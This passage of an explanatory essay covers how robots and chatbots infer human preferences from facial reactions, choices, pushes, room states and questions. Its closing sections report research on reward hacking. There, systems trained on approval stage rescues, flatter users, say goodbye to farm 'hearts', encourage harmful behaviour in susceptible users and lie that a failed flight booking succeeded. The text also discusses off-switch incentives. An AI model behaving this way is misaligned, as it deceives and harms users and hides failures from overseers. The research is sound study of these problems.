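The researchers first tested the network on sessions left out of its training data, though it had trained on other sessions with the same people. The network ranked the rewards significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). Without the gesture labels, it still did better than chance, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207).

In the second test, the bus learned live from ten new people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers had to recruit friends and test them at home, without paying them or letting them practise driving the bus. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus earned more than one that moved at random. In seven, the reward function it rated most probable at the end was one that led to the best behaviour. Two of the six possible reward functions put passengers first, so guessing would pick one of these about a third of the time. The probability the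 bus assigned to passengers coming first was fairly high in only three sessions.

In the third test, which used a different task, fourteen of the original participants watched a real robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin, where a can was worth +2 and anything else −1. The network, trained only on reactions to Robotaxi, scored how positive each moment of a person's reaction seemed. The researchers averaged these scores over each episode and everyone who watched it. When they ranked the eight episodes by these averages, τ was 0.70 (p = 0.034).

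This result suggests that people react to success with similar facial expressions, even in quite different tasks. But the network had already been trained on these people's faces, and the result depended on averaging across a whole group. The averages ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163, so they were more useful for ranking the episodes than for judging whether any one of them had gone well.

Cui and colleagues also trained networks to predict other quantities from people's faces, including the advantage of each action and how surprising it was. None did better than always predicting the average. They suspect this is because neighbouring moments in the video look almost identical but can have different labels. So the experiment couldn't show whether the faces were closer to TAMER's interpretation of feedback or COACH's.

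### What the researchers had made easier

Participants watched the bus alone, with no companion to laugh with, no departure board to read and nothing else to do. They had practised driving the bus, so they knew what each event meant. The researchers knew which outcomes participants wanted because they were paying them for those outcomes.

The system also had less to infer than the delivery robot would. It was given the times when the bus hit something, and it considered reactions only around those moments. It was also given the possible rewards, +6, −1 and −5, and only had to match them to objects. The delivery robot would not be told which of its movements people in the concourse cared about.

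The network's input contains nothing about the game, so the researchers could use it for sorting cans. But the input also lacks any context for a facial expression. The network's output for a frown would be the same whether the person was reacting to a parcel the robot had just dropped or to bright sunlight.

For the delivery robot, the most serious weakness may be that reactions to rewards of −1 and −5 looked so similar. When the researchers initially gave the system 90% confidence in a ranking that swapped those two rewards, it had more trouble recovering than from any other wrong starting belief they tried. The swap hardly matters for a bus that can pick up passengers instead. But the delivery robot has to choose between a late parcel, worth −1, and a close pass, worth either −5 or 0. That choice depends on how bad each outcome is, and faces seem to show this less reliably than they show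 that an outcome was bad.

### Predicting what people think of a robot guide

Researchers can also ask people what they think and train software to predict their answers, instead of paying them to want something. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) did this with 60 people in virtual reality in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*. Each participant followed a robot through a crowded warehouse without being told the destination. The robot navigated well for 40 seconds at a time, then spun on the spot or went the wrong way for 20 seconds. The researchers regularly paused the simulation and asked participants to rate how competent the robot was, how surprising it was and how clear its intentions were, each on a five-point scale.

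They then showed 100 other people eight-second recordings of 120 such moments and asked them to predict the ratings. Some recordings showed only an animated head that reproduced the participant's facial movements, as tracked by the headset. Others showed only a map with the robot, its destination, nearby obstacles and people, and where the participant was looking. The table shows how often the predictions of competence were exactly right. The random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, was generally the best model.

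| Evidence | Human judges | Random forest | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 19% | 33% | 21% |
| Map | 40% | 52% | 21% |
| Both | 42% | 52% | 20% |

People did no better than guessing when they saw only the faces. The software extracted some information from the faces, but they didn't help once it had the map. For surprise, adding the faces lowered its accuracy from 40% to 34%.

The animated heads may have lost subtle expressions, so real faces could be more informative. The map also had a big advantage because it showed what the robot was doing. Nearly anyone would call a robot incompetent if it drove away from its destination, so the software could often predict the rating without considering the participant's reaction. That is useful when everyone would judge a robot alike, but it wouldn't help the delivery robot find out whether this particular crowd minded its arm.

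Zhang and colleagues looked at the cases where the human judges and the software differed most. The human judges tended to do better when the robot switched between behaviours or the participant did something unusual, such as getting in the robot's way, while the software tended to do better when the robot mostly kept to one kind of behaviour.

Human judges and the software both did better when they only had to separate low ratings from medium and high ones. The judges' F1 scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.69. The software's average F1 on people it had not trained on rose from 0.25 to 0.62. Some of that increase occurs because guessing is easier with two possible answers than with five. Still, Zhang and colleagues reasonably recommend that robots start by detecting poor performance and then try to estimate finer differences.

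They also tested the method on a university campus, where 45 passers-by agreed to follow a real robot. Software trained and tested on these people reached F1 scores of about 0.6 on the two-way question, but they varied widely from person to person. The researchers left faces out, partly because the robot's cameras often couldn't see them. A delivery robot in a busy station would have the same problem.

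Vision-language models could in principle process the face and the scene together, without separate software for each. But the model that assigned false meanings to people's idle movements in the body-language test would also assign false rewards to them, and a robot trained on those rewards would change its behaviour in response to movements that meant nothing.

### Reactions to a partner in a game

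Participants in both of these experiments mostly watched or followed. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied people busy with their own task. They analysed webcam recordings of 194 people who each played two rounds of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. In one round, the partner came over to help while it still had enemies on its own side of the screen. In the other, it dealt with its own enemies first. Nobody told the players whether to cooperate or compete.

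Afterwards, 60% preferred the late helper, 26% preferred the early one and 14% had no preference. This task is closer to the delivery robot's problem than Robotaxi is, because people wanted different things and the software had to find out which. The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict each person's preference and scored the predictions by F1, averaged over the three answers. Always predicting "late" scored 0.25.

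| Model | Survey answers | With nonverbal reactions | Best with further context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The further context included what had happened in the game and facts about the player, such as how often she played video games. The model with the top score, 0.60, used the game data but not the facts about players, so adding all the context wasn't always best.

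Reactions improved three of the four models, but only slightly. The survey had already asked players whether they liked the partner and whether it was annoying, and those answers were still the most useful information. A robot in a station would not have survey answers, and Candon and colleagues did not report how well reactions would work without them. They also tried many more ways of preparing the nonverbal data than of preparing the survey answers, and reported the best result for each combination, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

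### When people stop reacting

Faces may become less informative as people get used to a robot. In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) analysed 72 people who played six rounds of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot. She added up the strength of all their facial movements whenever the robot's spaceship came over to help. Their faces moved more during these visits in the third and fourth rounds than in the last two.

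The later visits differed slightly from the earlier ones, because by then the robot came over only after finishing its own side. But a second dataset shows a similar pattern. Forty people posed for a robot photographer that joked, gave instructions and changed its position between shots. Their expressions faded slightly over 24 of its actions, although they tended to grow livelier during the build-up to each photo. The number of actions explained little of how expressive people were.

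A network trained on people's first few minutes with a robot could misread the calmer faces of people who are used to the robot as indifference. The robot might compensate by tracking how long each person has known it, or by using signals that depend less on the face.

A robot could learn from people's recorded brain activity. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that converts decoded brain signals into frequent rewards for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere while avoiding obstacles. It learned significantly better than an arm with only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with frequent rewards designed by hand. This method might suit someone who already controls a robot through a brain-computer interface, but commuters are unlikely to wear one to train a delivery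 robot.

A robot could also learn by watching what people do. Candon tested this with a robot that passed ingredients to people making pizzas. Each person had preferences about the order of the ingredients and how many should be on the table at once. The robot could learn these from button presses, from the person's own actions, or from both.

Her method, called PIE, assumes that the same preferences govern both partners' work:

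R_pref = w · (φ_R(s, a_R) + φ_H(s, a_H))

φ_R and φ_H describe how the robot's action and the person's action bear on each preference in situation s. The robot has to learn the weights w, which represent how much each preference matters. If someone doesn't take the sauce and waits for the cheese, the robot learns from her choice which to pass first next time.

PIE treats these actions as choices under the Boltzmann model, which fits actions better than gasps. An action can also give the robot more information than a disapproving button press. If the robot could have passed any of five ingredients, disapproval rules out only the one it passed, while a person who chooses an ingredient themselves has picked it over the other four.

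In simulation, combining button presses with actions gave an average error in the weights of 0.15, versus 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. But the simulated people pressed a button at every step, and real people press them less often. With 21 real participants making three pizzas each, the errors were 0.85 for the combination, 1.01 for buttons alone and 0.91 for actions alone. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

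Candon also calculated how often the robot would act against each person's preferences. The rate was 47% after learning from buttons, 33% after learning from actions and 36% after learning from both, so adding the buttons to the actions made no detectable improvement. Participants had chosen their preferences from a list that the robot knew in advance, so it never had to discover a preference outside that list, such as keeping the olives away from the mushrooms.

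## Learning from deliberate feedback and from questions

If the child's father tells the robot to keep its arm away from her, the robot no longer has to interpret his face. He has said what he is talking about, so the robot doesn't have to work out whether he was reacting to the departure board. He is also clearly complaining, whereas a gasp could express praise or alarm. If the robot then refuses to go near any passenger, he can tell it that it misunderstood him.

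People can also deliberately give a robot feedback by choosing between behaviours, pushing its arm or answering its questions. The robot still needs a reaction model for each of these, but the model can be simpler than the one for gasps because designers can usually assume that people choose, push and answer in favour of what they want.

### Choosing between two clips

The station could show people two short videos and ask which they prefer. One could show the robot catching a suitcase, and the other could show the robot rolling into the suitcase's path, which nobody in the concourse has seen it do.

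Early experiments with comparisons like this involved fairly simple tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work with deep neural networks, and it became the basis of RLHF. Their system runs three processes at once:

1. A program acts in a video game or a simulated world, and the software picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
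2. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to assign rewards that fit people's choices, while the program learns to earn more of those rewards.

To predict a choice, the reward model adds up its rewards over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

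P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952. It is the same as the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1.

Suppose the reward model gives the rolling clip a total of 1.5 and the catching clip 0.5. The probability that someone prefers rolling is then 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. Training minimizes −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picks rolling, which changes the model a little, and 1.31 if they pick catching, which changes it more.

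Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. This assumption lowers the 73% to 71%.

As with other choices, only the difference between the totals matters. People's answers could therefore show that they prefer rolling to catching, but not whether they like either one more than leaving the suitcase alone. To find that out, the station would have to include a clip of the robot standing by.

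The method needed little human time. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and each experiment used 30 minutes to five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But the contractors had read a short description of each task, so they were judging how well the clips fitted somebody else's goal. Commuters would be expressing their own wishes, and they might disagree with one another.

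Developers of language models now use the same approach with pairs of written answers. They typically start with a model already trained on a large amount of text and penalize it for moving too far from that starting point. Some have another AI model make many of the comparisons. Others skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* describes treating demonstrations and corrections as comparisons too. This lets a robot learn from several kinds of feedback together, as Jeon and colleagues' approach does.

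### Learning from a push

A father who pushes the robot's arm away from his daughter shows it that something is wrong and which way to move. Many robots would waste that information. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains that a common control method makes a robot behave like a spring, which gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go.

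Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong goal. Their robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path that the person wanted. It then compares the features of the two paths, such as their distance from a person, and updates the weight it gives to each feature:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the planned path)

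Here α controls how fast the robot learns. If the weight on distance from the child starts at 0.2 and α is 0.5, a push that raises the distance feature from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the weight to 0.4. The robot replans with this new weight, so it stays farther from her after the father lets go.

Ten people tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. They had to teach it to hold the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or avoid passing over a laptop. The robot that learned took less force and time to teach than one that only gave way, and it followed the desired path more closely. Participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.70 for the other robot. They did not find the learning robot more predictable.

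A push can also change things the person didn't mean to change. Someone who pushes the cup down towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the robot may learn that she likes tilted cups. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that the push changed most. In a second study, with twelve people, this worked better when the robot had both the cup's angle and its height wrong. When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed, and the robot learned the height less accurately.

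In both studies, the researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to participants in advance, so the researchers knew the pushes were corrections. In a crowded station, people will also bump into the arm by accident.

Still, a push could clarify an ambiguous gasp. Suppose the father pushes the arm away after the gasp, and such a push is ten times as likely if people disapproved of the catch as if they approved or were reacting to something else. The probability of disapproval then rises from 35% to 84%.

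### Clues in how people arrange a room

People also leave evidence of their wishes in their surroundings, as with the carpet that nobody had walked on. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around the room herself, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now.

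The robot's software considers the ways Alice could have behaved before it arrived. If θ stands for what she wants and s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, then

P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(history | θ) over every history that ends in s₀

The software looks for the wishes that make the present state of the room most likely. In small simulated worlds, it learned to walk around the vase. It also learned to pick apples after finding some in a basket, although nobody had given it that task. In another test, it learned to use up a battery to keep a toy train running. Methods that only penalized changes to the surroundings did worse on this test because they treated using the battery as damage.

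The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice was likely to take. She wouldn't have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was almost no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked into it. The delivery robot has a similar problem. A barrier around the station's play area is good evidence that staff want trolleys kept out, but nobody planned the concourse around robots with swinging arms, so the robot can learn little from the layout about how people want it to move its arms.

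Shah and colleagues gave the software a list of relevant features and an exact model of how the world works, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to learn both. Their program could reproduce a simulated movement skill from a single moment of it.

The state of a room can also conflict with what its owner says. If Alice's room is a mess, the robot may infer that she doesn't care about tidiness, even though she has asked it to clean up. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, say the robot should ideally ask her what to do, although their own robot just adds the rewards inferred from the room to the rewards from her request.

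### Why a helpful robot has reason to ask

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe learning what someone wants as a game that a human and a robot play together. Both receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and what the human wants, θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities during the game.

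Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone who loves coffee would try to get coffee for itself, but in the cooperative game it is rewarded when she gets coffee. The ordinary method also assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there, so it doesn't allow for her teaching the robot.

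Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about making paperclips and staples to show why a person might want to teach a robot. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples.

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot then makes | Value of its items |
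|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1, because the robot learns that she values the two almost equally.

This works only if the robot interprets her choice as she intends, and the theory assumes they can agree on a strategy beforehand. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a faster method for solving such games, and the method can also allow for human mistakes. But the robot still needs to know how the person chooses her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Commuters have no agreed strategy with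 a delivery robot, so it may not know whether a man shaking his head is teaching it or reacting to bad news he is reading.

Because the robot does well only when the human does, it has a reason to find out what she wants. It may also have a reason to wait for her decision. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the plan to her, with switching off worth 0. If she is rational, she allows the plan only when U isn't negative, so waiting is worth

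E[max(U, 0)]

This is never less than the robot could expect from acting immediately or switching itself off. It is more if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

The advantage can disappear if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer her an off switch, because it can be fairly sure of what it ought to do and she can't judge its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain what they want.

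### Is it worth asking about the gasp?

After the gasp, the delivery robot has to decide whether to keep catching suitcases with its arm for the rest of the day. If it stops, the station's staff will take over, which has a payoff of 0. The payoffs in the table are invented, and the probabilities come from the earlier example of Bayes' rule.

| Explanation for the gasp | Probability | Payoff if the robot repeats the catch | Payoff if it follows a reliable answer |
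|---|---|---|---|
| People approved | 0.47 | +10 | +10 |
| People disapproved | 0.35 | −20 | 0 |
| Something else caused it | 0.18 | +5 | +5 |
| **Expected value** | | **−1.4** | **5.6** |

If the robot doesn't ask, it should stop. Approval is the most likely explanation, but repeating the catch would be so bad if people disapproved that the expected value of repeating it is −1.4. With a reliable answer, the robot would stop only if people disapproved, for an expected value of 5.6. Asking bothers someone, which subtracts 1, so the expected value of asking is 4.6.

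Real answers are less reliable. If an answer is right with probability a, whatever the truth is, asking and following the answer is worth

5.6a − 7(1 − a) − 1

The 7 is the expected loss from wrongly repeating the catch (0.35 × 20). Asking is worth 3.3 if answers are right 90% of the time and 0.8 if they are right 70% of the time. Below about 63%, the robot should stop without asking.

Politeness could make false approval more common than false disapproval. If everyone who is happy with the catch says so, but half of those who disapprove also say it was fine, asking is worth 1.1. If two-thirds of those who disapprove say it was fine, asking is slightly worse than stopping.

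The robot also needs time to get an answer. If it stops when nobody replies, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a reliable reply is above 18% (1/5.6). If a suitcase is already falling towards a child, even a quick question takes too long, and waiting could lead to the −100 outcome from the first section. The robot should catch the suitcase and ask about the arm afterwards.

Whether the robot should ask depends on the stakes as well as on its uncertainty. If the penalty for disapproval were 2 instead of 20, and the robot were just as uncertain about the gasp, repeating the catch would be worth 4.9 and asking would still be worth 4.6. The robot should then repeat the catch without asking.

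The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks a question when its uncertainty about a person's goal outweighs a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily, which keeps the robot from asking too often. But the rule doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so it gives a possible mistake about a snack the same weight as an equally uncertain one about a child.

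### Experiments with machines that ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that makes this kind of calculation. A language model lists what the user might want, predicts how she would answer a question, and estimates how much better the assistant could do with the answer. REVOIR asks only if the estimated value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting immediately.

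It therefore avoids questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. For example, the delivery robot would repeat the catch whether people gasped from relief or admiration, so it doesn't ask which it was.

In a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, when users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often inferred that it should answer first and let them correct it. That would be a bad policy for a robot arm moving near a child, because the correction could come too late to prevent an injury.

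Language models don't reliably make these decisions well on their own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask when necessary either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help.

Training can improve how well a robot judges when to ask a question. The system in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time. The second figure matters because a system could score 100% on the first by questioning every instruction.

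*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying unclear goals would raise AI agents' success rate by 15.3 percentage points. But in *Asking What Matters* (2026), extra questions often failed to improve results, or made them worse by adding irrelevant information. The paper presents a model that asks about programming tasks before another model starts work. It matched GPT-5's results (36.80%) with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

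Simulated users answered the questions in both that study and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments. Unlike real people, simulated users don't get bored or walk away, so these results may overstate how well the systems would work in practice.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to decide when a robot exploring tunnel-like spaces should alert its operator. The software learned to predict whether the robot could make progress alone and whether a person's help would be useful. Many robots instead send an alert whenever they have barely moved for a certain time, even if the operator can't do much about it. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, the trained software sent fewer unnecessary alerts and the robot explored more efficiently. The software helped novices without making experts perform worse.

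Asking questions that are easy to answer can also help a robot. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) had a robot identify which of several similar objects a user meant. Difficult questions can lead to wrong or uncertain answers, so their system bases its questions on how easily people can answer them as well as on how many objects the answers would rule out. It found the right object in 88.5% of cases on a set of 120 scenes.

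### Measuring the burden on people

Researchers disagree on how to count the cost of a question. *PACT* (2026) combines accuracy and burden in a single score:

score = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that asks one question at every step and always gets the task right scores 0.5, while one that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores higher, at 0.6. That ranking might be fair for a robot fetching cutlery, but a 40% error rate would be far worse than a lot of questions if the robot were swinging its arm near children.

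The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) asks a question when it is unsure what the person wants, and asks for hands-on help only if none of the actions it is considering would work. The researchers measured burden as the share of steps in which a person intervened, counting each question as one step. On a block-insertion task, the system's rate was 0.05. One alternative had a rate of 0.26, and another, in which a person watches the robot and steps in when it goes wrong, had a rate of 0.06. The measure leaves out the effort of watching, so the small gap between 0.05 and 0.06 does not capture the full difference in burden.

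Another approach is to decide how much failure is acceptable and then set the robot's threshold for asking to match. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses the threshold by running complete tasks, because a small early mistake can ruin everything that follows. For the delivery robot, somebody would still have to decide whether an upset father counts as a failure.

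### When people can't give a good answer

Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare hundreds or thousands of clips. Commuters would be answering for free and might put up with only one question a week. Jiang and colleagues warn that too many alerts can frustrate operators and make them stop paying attention. A tired person may press any button to dismiss a question, and the robot would record that as a preference.

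The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. The father hurrying his daughter away from the arm, for example, is unlikely to stop for a survey. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes research that compared verbal, emotional and playful ways for a robot to ask for help in public. The approach affected people's willingness to help. A playful robot might get more answers, but perhaps mostly from people who already like robots.

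Even a willing and honest person can't judge what they didn't see. The man behind the pillar would sincerely tell the robot never to do that again, because he thinks it malfunctioned. The robot should first ask whether he saw the suitcase. His answer would show whether to ask him about the arm straight away or explain what happened first, though it wouldn't reveal what he wants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that a question can be useful because it makes a later question more informative. A method that looks only one question ahead, as REVOIR does, could miss that value.

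The robot could also tell people what it has concluded. Losey reports that people teach better when they know what a robot has and hasn't understood. If the robot says, "I will stop catching suitcases", the father can reply that he only wants it to keep its arm farther from his daughter's face.

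## What happens when a system is trained to produce good reactions

The father's reply is useful because the robot treats it as information about what he wants. If its designers had instead given it a point for every pleased reply, it could have earned points by saying whatever people like to hear. Its arm could have gone on passing his daughter's face as long as he didn't notice.

A robot can treat people's reactions as evidence or as its goal. If it treats them as evidence, it picks the action a with the highest E[R(a) | reactions so far], which is how good it expects a to be for people, given the reactions it has observed. If it treats them as its goal, it picks the action with the highest E[reaction to a]. The two rules often lead to the same action, since people tend to clap at things that benefit them. They lead to different choices when an action can change the reaction without doing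 anyone any good.

Suppose the robot sees a loose strap on a loaded trolley. Tightening it would keep the suitcase from falling, but nobody would applaud. A robot that earns points for applause does better by waiting for the suitcase to fall and catching it in front of everyone, even though it will occasionally miss. A robot that loses points for gasps could move its riskiest work to a service corridor, because a single child there can't produce fifty gasps, however close the robot's arm comes to them.

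A robot that uses reactions as evidence gains nothing by staging a catch or working out of sight. Applause for a staged catch provides very little evidence about whether people wanted the suitcase to fall, and working out of sight deprives the robot of information. The EMPATHIC bus was safer in this respect because it used people's faces to rank objects, then drove towards the highest-ranked one whether or not anyone smiled.

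### How a small error grows

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens for *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They consider training that rewards high scores but penalizes a system for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal result is

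new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β measures how hard training pushes for a high score, not how consistently a person chooses.

Suppose the delivery robot initially stages one rescue in ten and quietly prevents the other accidents. A quiet rescue is really worth 1 and a staged one 0. The software that predicts people's approval gets these values right except for one staged rescue in a hundred, which is so spectacular that it scores 5, so the software is wrong about only one rescue in a thousand. The table applies the formula to these invented numbers.

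| Training pressure (β) | Share of rescues staged | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 9% | 1.2 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 77% | 4.1 | 0.23 |

Gentle training helps slightly, because quiet rescues score better on average. But when β is 2, the formula multiplies the probability of a spectacular rescue by exp(10), or about 22,000, and that of a quiet one by only exp(2), or about 7. It then scales the results to add up to 1, and the rare mistake becomes the dominant outcome. The average score rises throughout the table, so a designer who watched only the score would think training was going well.

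The formula multiplies the old probabilities, so it can't create behaviour that never occurred before. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model already gives the same answer almost every time, whatever the user believes, training has little to amplify.

The researchers also measured errors of this kind in real reward models. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the rest. Selecting more strongly for a high score can therefore make a model more or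 less honest, depending on whether the scores favor agreement or correction.

Training on people's preferences doesn't explain all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even models that had not yet had preference training gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more weight if the suggestion supposedly came from a professor. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every later version.

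### Hearts and goodbyes

Companies have trained language models on the reactions of very large crowds. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, or "love" reaction, to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages get one. They chose hearts as a training signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

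The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. The model's average scores correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in how many hearts users gave across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts.

The predicted hearts then became part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Users were randomly assigned to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

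| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the 28% gain came while maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall they report later.

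The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation they enjoyed. As a result, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message in the training data to get a heart. The reward model learned this pattern correctly, but people were giving the heart for the conversation, and saying goodbye sooner doesn't make a conversation better. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

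Suppose crowds applaud as the delivery robot lowers its arm after a catch. A robot trained to earn applause might learn to raise and lower its arm repeatedly.

The later paper *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with a chatbot used by the public. Its users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and to skip it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. Models of these reactions therefore favoured long answers over questions. They also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had been earlier in the conversation, which is a credit-assignment error. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on these models and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

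### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

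The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about training on reactions than Meta's experiment, which varied only the weight on hearts.

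The episode is better evidence of how such a problem gets past testing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it because of their reactions. OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy at the time. If training has taught a model to please users, measuring whether users are pleased is unlikely to reveal the problem.

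### Treating susceptible people differently

A system that can tell people apart may learn to please each of them differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot for advice about problems such as drug use. A small share of them rated it highly if it encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the rest preferred sound advice.

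Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. A robot in the concourse could likewise learn to swing its arm dramatically near the few people who clap and behave properly near everyone else, including the inspector.

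In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and failed, but the user couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder to detect. Mixing in safety training improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

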